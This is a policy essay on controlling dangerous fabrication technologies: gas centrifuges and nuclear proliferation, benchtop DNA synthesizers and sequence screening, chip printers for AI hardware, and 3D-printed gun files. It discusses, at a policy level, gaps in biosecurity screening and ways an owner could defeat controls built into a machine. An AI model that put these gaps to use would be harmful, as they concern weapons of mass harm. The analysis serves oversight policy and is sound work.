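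This control would be easy to lose. If Phoenix's figures are right, a buyer of one unrestricted factory could copy it within a day and then supply other people. A rival could also develop its own factory. *Engines of Creation* suggests that the first builder destroy the records of how it made its earliest assemblers, so that others would have to start from ordinary chemistry. Drexler calls this a delaying tactic, and it would probably delay rivals less now that AI can help them design proteins.

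He also expected the first builder to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a while and perhaps use it to stop others from catching up. A rival that foresaw this might attack before the machine was ready, so governments would have to agree on inspections or sharing before anyone succeeded. They would probably have some warning. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that someone watching the field closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden advance, unless it came from a secret government programme. The interviewees disagreed about how plausible such a programme was.

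## How the gas centrifuge weakened controls on uranium enrichment

Nobody has built a nanofactory, but the gas centrifuge has already weakened one supply-side control by making uranium enrichment possible with smaller, cheaper equipment. In the 1940s and 1950s, enriching uranium required plants so large that few countries could afford one. Gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that engineers made practical after the Second World War, could enrich uranium in an ordinary building.

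Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need lightly enriched uranium, while a uranium bomb needs it highly enriched. A bomb can also use plutonium, which is made in a reactor. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making the material for a bomb as the most difficult step in building one. Whoever controlled reactors and enrichment plants therefore had a good chance of controlling who could build nuclear weapons.

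### From 44 acres to a school cafeteria

The wartime Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up because they kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). It turned to gaseous diffusion instead and built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, writes that the plant employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. An official history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's document service, puts the area at about 60 acres.

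In the same passage, reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp says that by the 1960s a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would have fitted in a high-school cafeteria. One diesel generator could power it, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The French nuclear company Orano compares two commercial plants.

| Comparison | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges | Reported by |
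|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 44 acres (Oak Ridge) | A school cafeteria (one bomb a year) | Milan, quoting Kemp |
| Power for a small weapons plant, 1960 estimate | Hundreds or thousands of megawatts | 4 megawatts | National Security Archive |
| Power per square metre | 10,000 watts | 160 watts | Wood and colleagues |
| French commercial plants | 2,500 megawatts | 50 megawatts | Orano |

The first row exaggerates the difference because Oak Ridge was built to produce far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The French comparison is fairer because the centrifuge plant replaced the diffusion plant, which closed after 33 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

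Power use per square metre may matter most to an overseer. A centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a typical food-service building, so infrared images can't distinguish it from its neighbours. With centrifuges, governments lost the two signs, size and heat, that had made a secret diffusion plant hard to hide.

### What American officials expected in 1960

John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1960 that a centrifuge plant "could be simply housed" and that its operation would be hard to detect. Union Carbide, a contractor, estimated that year that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons material with centrifuges. It estimated about eight years for a country with little industry, which would also need help from a more advanced country. In 1964 Union Carbide raised its estimate for the industrial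 countries to eight years, or five if they knew something of the American work.

The commission wanted West Germany and the Netherlands, which were developing centrifuges openly, to make their research secret. But American diplomats expected the Germans to resist, because secrecy might make their neighbours suspect a weapons programme. One official thought that another 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills. The commission's staff accepted that secrecy could protect only the latest improvements, so they also recommended safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

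American policy also gave other countries a reason to want centrifuges. To limit the spread of plutonium, the United States promoted reactors that were poor at making it. But these reactors ran on enriched uranium, which only the major nuclear powers could readily supply. Countries including the Netherlands, Japan and Sweden started centrifuge programmes, at least nominally to supply themselves. In 1973 the United States feared a shortage and briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium, which made self-sufficiency look even more important.

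Opponents of chip export controls make a similar argument about China. The resemblance is limited because many of the countries that wanted to enrich uranium themselves were American allies, and the technology they needed was fairly cheap.

### Kemp's case against relying on export controls

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He had studied the history of 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

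According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), 17 of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control. Fourteen developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years. At Union Carbide, a team of no more than 15 learned to make all the parts and had a small group of centrifuges working together within 15 months.

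The Union Carbide team's design, however, came from the Soviet Union, where an Austrian prisoner of war, Gernot Zippe, had helped to develop a simple and reliable centrifuge. After his release, the Americans brought him to the University of Virginia, where he reproduced the work between 1958 and 1960. The Manhattan Project had failed to build a practical centrifuge despite having far greater resources, so Zippe's knowledge probably explains at least some of the Union Carbide team's speed. Kemp could reply that a modern state would have a similar advantage, because essentially all the design information is now public.

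Building a prototype also takes much less work than building a weapons plant. Union Carbide's estimates of five to nine years included building many centrifuges and running them together, which may be why they are so much longer than Kemp's one to two years.

Another weakness of Kemp's count is that it includes only the 20 countries that succeeded. It shows that many countries could develop centrifuges alone, but not how many others would fail if they tried. Several of the early starters, such as Britain, West Germany and Japan, had much stronger industries than most countries that have worried inspectors since. Kemp acknowledges that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

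### The Khan network

Some countries got around the controls by buying what they could not easily make. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he copied Urenco's centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan. He used his European contacts to equip a plant there, which produced the material for Pakistan's first bomb.

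Khan later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints abroad. According to Wood and colleagues, Iraq refused his offer because it feared a trap, but Iran and Libya bought from him. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and kept its programme secret for more than 15 years. North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology from Pakistan.

Khan's sales show that one employee with access to the right documents can cause a chokepoint to fail. Once Pakistan had the designs and working machines, Urenco's governments no longer controlled who could get them. Pakistan could become an alternative supplier without being a better manufacturer than Urenco.

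But Khan's customers are also evidence against Kemp. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in the US Department of Energy's archive, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves and looked for foreign suppliers. Some may have been able to do so but preferred a quicker route. Even so, the states that caused the most concern seem to have found foreign help valuable, and supplier governments could try to disrupt it.

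The United States and its allies tried to stop Pakistan's purchases, but according to the National Security Archive the effort was half-hearted because Washington had other Cold War priorities. Sokolski also says the United States had intelligence about Khan but did not act on it. Pakistan's success is therefore weaker evidence of the limits of strict export controls than it seems.

### How much did the controls achieve?

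Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), broadly agrees with Kemp. But in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. The controls force a state to develop its own machines and solve the problems that arise, and they make high-performance centrifuges harder to get. This delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive, even if it eventually succeeds.

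Weapons programmes have become slower. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) counts seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more have launched projects since then. Only three of those had built a bomb when he wrote, and they took about 17 years on average, although the technology was older and better known.

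Hymans attributes those ten extra years to bad management rather than export controls. He thinks political leaders interfered in their scientists' work in many of the later projects. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he points out that if technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster and failed less often. The average of 17 years is also based on only three successes. Controls probably account for some of the delay, since a badly run programme has more trouble replacing parts it cannot buy, but these figures can't show how much.

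Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) gives better evidence that suppliers have influence. A nuclear energy programme gives a country more of the skills it would need for a bomb, but Miller finds that politics counteracts this. Most programmes depend on foreign trade and supplies, which sanctions could cut off, and foreign intelligence agencies can monitor their purchases. On this account, suppliers can restrain even a country with the technical ability to build a weapon, mainly because it has trade and supplies to lose.

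Buying parts abroad can expose a centrifuge programme, as it did in Libya. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme later that year, and most of its centrifuge equipment went to the United States. A state that made every part at home would leave intelligence agencies much less to find.

### Enriched uranium is not yet a weapon

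A state that has enough enriched uranium still has to design and build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and interviews with designers to argue that designing and building one depends on tacit knowledge as well as published physics. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, some of their skill would be lost, and a later team would have to reinvent it.

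The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated this work. According to an account of the research in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering the physicists had not expected.

The need for tacit knowledge may also delay a project after control of enrichment has weakened. But all seven early projects succeeded despite it, so it seems more likely to slow a determined state than to stop one. Inspectors also have less to look for than they would with a factory, because a small group of designers can work without an unusual building or a large power supply.

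### From denying the technology to inspecting its use

As denial became less reliable, controls depended more on inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. They aim to discover a violation early enough for other governments to respond, since inspectors can't physically stop a state from making a bomb.

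Centrifuges make it harder to keep declared enrichment plants from being used for weapons and to find secret ones. Wood and colleagues explain that a declared plant can switch from reactor fuel to weapons material before diplomacy has time to work. A secret plant is difficult to find unless inspectors already have some idea where to look. Rules about who may own a plant don't solve the problem, because a country with reactors, or even plans for them, can say it needs its own fuel supply.

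Iraq hid much of its nuclear work from inspectors until the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including workshops that make centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The IAEA also expanded environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and laboratories test the samples for traces of nuclear material.

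These methods worked together in Iran. An opposition group revealed the country's secret site at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors then discovered undeclared enrichment experiments and traces of highly enriched uranium. Export controls had not stopped Iran's purchases, but the traces suggested that some of its equipment had come from abroad.

Inspectors still depend on the state's cooperation. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and followed it voluntarily for a time, but never ratified it. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of its most highly enriched uranium.

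In Sokolski's book, two former heads of IAEA safeguards recommend stronger powers. Olli Heinonen wants the agency to use short-notice special inspections more often. Pierre Goldschmidt wants the UN Security Council to agree in advance on penalties for any country that breaks the rules, so that its allies could not protect it so easily. Sokolski doubts that governments will adopt these ideas.

Kemp would do more to make states not want nuclear weapons. He told MIT News that most countries with centrifuges have not built a bomb, often because they value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. Governments can strengthen that restraint by easing the threats that make a state want a bomb and by making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of status. This is slow and offers little protection against a leader who believes that only a bomb will keep him in power.

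The NPT's record is nevertheless fairly good. Jenkins wrote in 2014 that only nine states were known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining the treaty. By his count, all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon.

### Why chips are not quite like uranium

When inspectors lost control of enrichment, they could still control uranium itself, because every enrichment plant needs it, relatively few industries use it, and it leaves traces. Chipmaking has no equally distinctive raw material to track, since silicon wafers and process gases have many other buyers.

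Enriched uranium also has few buyers, mainly companies that run nuclear reactors. According to Orano, its French plant can supply the equivalent of 70 reactors, so the world needs only a few such plants. A new plant in a country without reactors would raise suspicion. AI chips have many more customers, and almost any government or company could give a believable commercial reason for making them.

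The quantity a country needs makes AI chips easier to control than enriched uranium. A centrifuge plant that can supply one bomb a year changes a country's military position, but a newcomer to chipmaking has to produce many thousands of AI chips before they make much difference. Even a small modern fab costs hundreds of times as much as Kemp's $20 million centrifuge plant.

Chip technology also keeps advancing. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), observed that the technology needed for nuclear weapons had "remained static" while states' own abilities had steadily grown. A centrifuge design from the 1960s can still produce material for a bomb, so the level of technology a state needed did not rise. A new chipmaker has to catch up with TSMC, which advances every few years, and export controls can keep the newcomer behind even while it improves.

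How much protection this provides depends on what an overseer is trying to prevent. Being several years behind matters a great deal if the aim is to keep a rival from having the most powerful AI. It matters less if the aim is to keep anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, because that level, like the requirements for a bomb, does not rise over time. Older chips might be enough to reach it, and better algorithms may reduce the computing power needed.

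## Benchtop DNA synthesizers and controls inside the machine

When centrifuges made enrichment plants easy to hide, inspectors could still track the uranium. Synthetic DNA has no equally distinctive raw material, so governments are trying to put a control inside the machine that makes it. Laboratories have mostly ordered DNA from specialist companies, which can check who is buying and what the DNA might do. A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA, and nobody outside checks it unless the machine's manufacturer has arranged for that. A room-sized fab would create the same problem for chips, because its owner could make a chip without showing the design to a foundry.

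### From mail order to the laboratory bench

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and their order is its sequence. A researcher who needs a particular sequence sends it to a supplier as a text file, and the supplier builds the DNA and ships it. Many suppliers screen the order first. They compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fill, delay or reject the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that industry leaders formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. In 2023 nearly all synthetic DNA still came from central suppliers that screened orders, according to Carter's *Benchtop DNA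 Synthesis Devices*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit.

With a benchtop synthesizer, a laboratory can make DNA itself instead of waiting days or weeks for a delivery. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* reports that scientists used one such machine, DNA Script's SYNTAX, to make material for COVID-19 tests. Prices range from roughly ten thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, so many university laboratories can afford one.

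The machines are much less capable than a good supplier. IFP, an American think tank, says the longest DNA they can make is about 120 base pairs, and several models have limits below 80. A typical gene has a thousand or more base pairs, and the viral genome in IFP's example has 12,000. IFP considers it very challenging to build anything that long from such short pieces.

A synthesizer adds one base at a time, so errors accumulate as they do over the steps of making a chip. If each addition succeeds 99% of the time, about 30% of the chains reach 120 bases without a mistake, but almost none reach 1,000. IFP expects better automation and the use of enzymes, proteins that cells use to build DNA, to reduce errors. It also expects AI design tools to increase demand for synthesizers. The 120-base limit is therefore unlikely to last.

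For now, owners depend on the maker for software updates, repairs and, often, cartridges of chemicals. Telesis Bio's BioXp machines have increased this dependence by assembling whole genes from a kit of short pieces that the company makes for each order. The company can screen the design before it ships the kit, even though the customer's machine assembles the gene.

### Where a control can go

The simplest control is to vet buyers. Makers sell few machines compared with the number of DNA orders, so they can check each buyer thoroughly. But that check has to cover everything the machine will ever make, and a university machine may have dozens of users. The 2024 US screening framework therefore also expected makers to set up verified user accounts, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*.

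Vetting fails if the buyer sells the machine to someone the maker would have refused. The 2024 framework asked makers to track transfers to new users, which works only if owners report them or the machine has to contact its maker. Old machines are even harder to control because the new American policy covers only new ones, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. Used equipment matters for chips too, since the Shenzhen laboratory built its lithography prototype partly from second-hand ASML parts.

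Makers can also build screening into the device. Before starting a job, the machine compares the requested sequence with a stored database and rejects the job if it finds a match. This needs no internet connection and keeps the laboratory's designs private. But the database goes out of date, and the software has to withstand an owner who can tamper with the machine undisturbed for months. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline, according to a news item listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If so, screening inside the device would depend less on a complete database, although the model would need updates too.

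With network authorization, the machine sends each sequence to an outside screening server and makes the DNA only if the server approves it. The screening service can update its database for every machine at once, and engineers can watch for attempts to fool it. But a laboratory cannot use the machine when the server or the connection is down, and some companies keep their research off the internet for security reasons.

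Logs record who made which sequence and when. They don't block synthesis by themselves, but investigators can use them to trace a dangerous product afterwards, and a user who knows this may be deterred. They work only if somebody reads them and the owner can't edit them. Under the new American policy, suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

If a synthesizer runs only on its maker's cartridges, the maker can keep checking the owner after the sale, and can stop supplying one who fails a later review or whose purchases don't match the logs. The 2024 framework asked makers to sell proprietary reagents, the chemicals that only they supply, solely to legitimate customers. Many makers would want to tie their cartridges anyway, because they earn money on every refill. But those profits also attract competitors, and owners dislike paying a monopolist, so the control lasts only as long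 as the maker remains the sole source. Drexler's artificial "vitamin" for nanotechnology would work the same way and have the same weakness.

No single control is strong, but the controls can support one another. Requiring a machine to get authorization for every job also reveals its location, and a stolen machine becomes useless once it runs out of cartridges.

### What the law requires

American rules have so far relied on research funding. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services extended its voluntary guidance to benchtop machines, which were becoming "increasingly common in modern laboratories", according to the Federal Register (2023). OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, then made screening a condition of federal research funding. Suppliers and synthesizer makers declared their own compliance. Makers were to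 add screening to the device from 13 October 2026, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024).

When that date arrived, the framework's status was unsettled. President Trump had rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025, and a second order, on 5 May 2025, had told agencies to revise or replace it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The new policy, NSTM-6, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy DNA and synthesizers only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 bases or more with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It may work offline only to a limited extent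 and under conditions that NIST has checked.

An institution covered by the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But a private company or individual who takes no federal money does not have to comply.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who has to comply | Benchtop machines |
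|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | Nobody | Makers should screen sequences and customers |
| US policy NSTM-6 | Binding, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business | New machines must refuse unauthorized jobs |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Not yet law | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment in the US | Same group of duties as DNA suppliers, including for resellers |
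| EU Biotech Act | Proposal | Suppliers of high-risk products and machines in the EU | Screening and reporting duties |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody | Covers makers as well as DNA suppliers |

One older control is binding regardless of who funds the research. The United States and other members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, require export licences for automated machines that can make DNA longer than about 1,500 bases. The machines in IFP's survey can only make DNA far shorter than that. Governments similarly restricted lithography machines by overlay accuracy.

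Congress could extend screening to everyone. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) covers anyone who sells synthesis equipment to people in the United States. The bill also provides for audits and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to a summary by the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. A House bill, H.R. 10197, is narrower. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. A law would also prevent a president from dropping the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already recommended clearer authority from Congress to regulate laboratories that receive no federal funding.

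Part of the problem in Europe is that national screening rules differ or are absent, as the European Commission describes them. The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would replace them with common duties, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, but the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on a text.

### How well screening works

The best recent evidence comes from a study published in *Science* in October 2025, which tested whether screening software would recognise proteins that AI had redesigned and found that some got past it. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers reported that the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They ran these tests on computers and did not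 show that any of the designs would be dangerous. It is encouraging that companies can repair a known gap so quickly, but the result also means that a machine becomes less safe every year if nobody updates its software.

Even good screening software achieves little at suppliers that don't use it. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers and machine makers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes both targets as conditions for victory, and they suggest how far the industry still has to go. NIST's planned tests of suppliers may eventually provide a measured rate instead of a target.

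False alarms also matter. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 10,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time employees. A large supplier can manage this, but the owner of a benchtop machine bought it to avoid waiting and will be much less patient while somebody reviews a flagged job.

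Even perfect screening would cover only one route to a dangerous pathogen. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* stresses that turning DNA into a weapon still takes many steps and extensive expertise, and few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial completed even the core tasks. James Demmitt, head of the synthesizer maker Biolytic, claims only that screening stops accidental and casual misuse. That may be the right expectation, since a control that stops most amateurs is useful even if it would not stop a government laboratory.

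### Cost, secrecy and machines outside the rules

Suppliers complain that screening costs money and puts them at a disadvantage against competitors that skip it. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an analysis for Britain that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, and expects broadly similar results in the United States. Any such ratio depends heavily on a guess about how often attacks would happen without screening, so it should not carry much weight. The paper's point about competition is stronger. If everyone has to screen, careful companies no longer lose customers to careless ones, which may be why major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Free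 screening tools and an independent tester would reduce that risk.

Biotech companies worry instead that a screening service will see their new sequences, which can be very valuable. SecureDNA, a free service, addresses much of this concern by comparing sequences in encrypted form, so it can report a match without reading the customer's order. If it finds a match, someone usually has to ask what the sequence is for, and the order is then no longer private. Most laboratories would rarely be asked.

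The objection that some makers will stay outside the system is harder to answer. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, though this counts companies rather than output. American rules can influence foreign companies that want American customers, and Hopkins thinks this incentive may spread screening abroad without a diplomatic agreement. But the rules give no such incentive to makers that sell only elsewhere. ChinaTalk wants the US government to raise screening in its AI talks with China, since screening would be a small burden for both countries and neither has a strong reason to refuse.

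People could also build synthesizers without screening from published designs, which cannot be recalled once they are public. A homemade machine would need a very low error rate per base to make long DNA, and its builder would have to maintain it without a manufacturer. Controls on commercial machines are worth having while homemade machines are much worse. If homemade machines became as good, the controls would mainly restrict people who obey them.

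### Could a chip printer refuse to print AI chips?

DNA policy suggests that when production moves to the customer, control can move from the product to the machine that makes it. This requires that the machines come from few enough makers for a government to supervise, and that someone can tell which products are dangerous. A chip printer, such as an electron-beam writer in one of Fab2's proposed small fabs, might meet the first condition for a while. Specialist companies make the accurate writers, which already read the pattern from a file, so a maker could design its machines to require authorization before printing. Some lawmakers want 3D printers to block gun files in the same way.

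Dangerous products are easier to list for DNA than for chips. Screeners can start with the pathogens and toxins that scientists have already studied. An exact 50-base match with a known pathogen is almost never due to chance, because there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of that length. However, harmless relatives of the pathogen can share some of its genes.

Even so, regulators are finding lists too narrow. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), the American standard was due to cover sequences with dangerous functions from 13 October 2026, whether or not they resemble anything on a list, but the promised guidance had not appeared by early October. NSTM-6 has since made NIST responsible for maintaining the list and the method for deciding what belongs on it. In July 2026, American policy on risky research similarly moved from named agents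 to a broader test of risk, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

A list of forbidden AI chips would be weaker. A printer could recognise Nvidia's exact layout for the B200, but engineers can arrange the same circuits in many different ways, and none of the layout's small parts is dangerous by itself. AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers, as do the chips in game consoles, phones and weather-forecasting computers.

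It would be more practical to judge a design by what it can do. Software could estimate from the layout how many calculations a chip performs per second, how fast it reaches its memory and how well it connects to other chips. American export controls already define restricted AI chips by performance instead of by name. But a printer that blocked any chip as fast as a B200 would still print V100s, and 18 of those match one B200. A limit low enough to exclude the V100 would probably exclude many ordinary graphics processors too.

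The printer would therefore have to keep count. It could report how many chips of each design it made, and its permission could run out at an agreed total. This would work more like an electricity meter than like DNA screening. It could also miss more without serious harm, because a single missed pathogen could be a catastrophe, while a single missed AI chip would matter little. Matching 10,000 B200s would take 180,000 V100s. Suppose an electron-beam writer could make 110 V100s a year, which is generous because its beam would be too wide for their finest patterns. One unmonitored writer would then need more than 1,600 years, and a thousand would need more than a year and a half. An overseer could therefore tolerate some broken meters, provided the same party did not control them all.

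Another option is to require approval for every new design before it is printed. For AI chips, the number of reviews would be manageable, because a design takes months of work and is then printed thousands of times. The requirement would burden people making prototypes, who might change a design several times a day, but exempting small batches would remove most of that burden. Chip designers would guard their layouts at least as closely as biotech companies guard their sequences, and nobody has yet shown that encrypted software, which can find a matching stretch of DNA, can also judge a chip's performance.

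The most important difference between DNA synthesizers and chip printers may be who owns them. DNA controls are aimed mainly at individuals and small groups, and most synthesizer owners are laboratories that would rather comply than lose their supplier. The most worrying owner of a chip printer could be a government, with engineers to open the machine, replace its control computer and make the consumables. The graduates who dismantle lithography parts in Shenzhen are already doing similar work on much harder equipment. A lock inside the printer would delay such an owner, and the overseer might get a warning when the machine stops reporting.

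## 3D-printed guns and the attempt to control design files

After years of attempts to control gun design files, some American states now want locks inside ordinary 3D printers, which build plastic objects layer by layer from a digital file. A printer costs a few hundred dollars, so anyone with a gun design can try to make the gun without a factory. Printed guns are therefore a test of how much a government can achieve by controlling information once fabrication is cheap.

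### A file that nobody could recall

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, put files online for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot. Within days the State Department told the company to remove the files while the department decided whether export controls on arms covered them. Posting them might count as an export because foreigners could download them. The company complied, but people had reportedly already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

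Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015. An appeals court refused in 2016 to let the company republish its files while the case continued, partly because publication would be permanent even if the government later won. The State Department settled in late June 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. According to the Second Amendment Foundation's *Defense Distributed v. Platkin*, the company then posted files under a State Department licence. Washington and other states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on 31 July, a few days after the files went back online. In 2020 the federal government moved control of such files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post printer-ready gun files openly on the internet.

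States also acted on their own. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files in 2018, and the legislature then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) reports that the company responded by mailing the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards for a few months in 2018. It has published them online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States.

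New Jersey has therefore changed how one identifiable company behaves. It has much less influence over anonymous people who share copies of the design files, and someone who wants to make a gun needs only one copy.

### Is a gun file speech?

Defense Distributed argues that New Jersey's law violates the First Amendment because computer code is speech. The argument comes from disputes around 2000, two of them about encryption software. In one, judges found that a professor's source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used such code to explain ideas to one another, but the court later withdrew that opinion. In the other, judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

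In a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the judges held that code can be speech when one programmer writes it for another, but never when it is a command to a computer. They upheld the ban on distributing the software because the ban applied to what the program did rather than to any idea it expressed. Code that counts as speech can therefore still be regulated.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that anyone who claims free-speech protection for code must show that people use it, or mean to use it, to express something. Defense Distributed's complaint listed many kinds of files, from plain text about gun laws to technical models of gun parts, but did not give the court enough facts to judge how expressive they were. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether any particular file is protected.

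Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the court refused in April to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech. The Supreme Court has told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

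The Third Circuit's distinction is reasonable but will be hard to apply, because an engineer can use a file to learn how a part works and a printer can use the same file to make it. The outcome matters a great deal for free speech but less for the supply of guns, since even a complete victory for New Jersey would leave existing copies of the files in circulation.

### Kits and the Supreme Court

Both kits and printers can produce "ghost guns", which have no serial number. A kit contains factory-made parts, often including an unfinished frame or receiver, the main structural part of a gun, which the buyer completes at home. Federal law requires licensed manufacturers to put a serial number on the frame or receiver, but ATF, the agency that regulates guns, did not previously count many unfinished ones as firearms. Companies could therefore sell them without serial numbers or background checks,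 as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains.

ATF changed its definitions in 2022 to include kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily complete. Gun manufacturers and others sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025 by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that a word like "weapon" describes an object by its purpose, so it can cover an unfinished object whose purpose is obvious. Completing some kits also took no more time and effort than converting a starter gun, which the law already covers. The Court decided only that the rule was valid for at least some kits, so sellers can still challenge how it applies to particular products.

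The rule may not survive in its present form. According to *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* (Kang, 2026), a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that it violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms. *VanDerStok* concerned only whether ATF had followed the law Congress passed, so it did not settle the constitutional question.

Even if the rule survives, it mainly regulates businesses. Someone who prints a frame from raw plastic doesn't need to buy a kit, and federal law doesn't require people who make guns for personal use to mark them. A licensed dealer who later acquires such a gun must add a serial number within seven days, but a criminal is unlikely to take the gun to a dealer.

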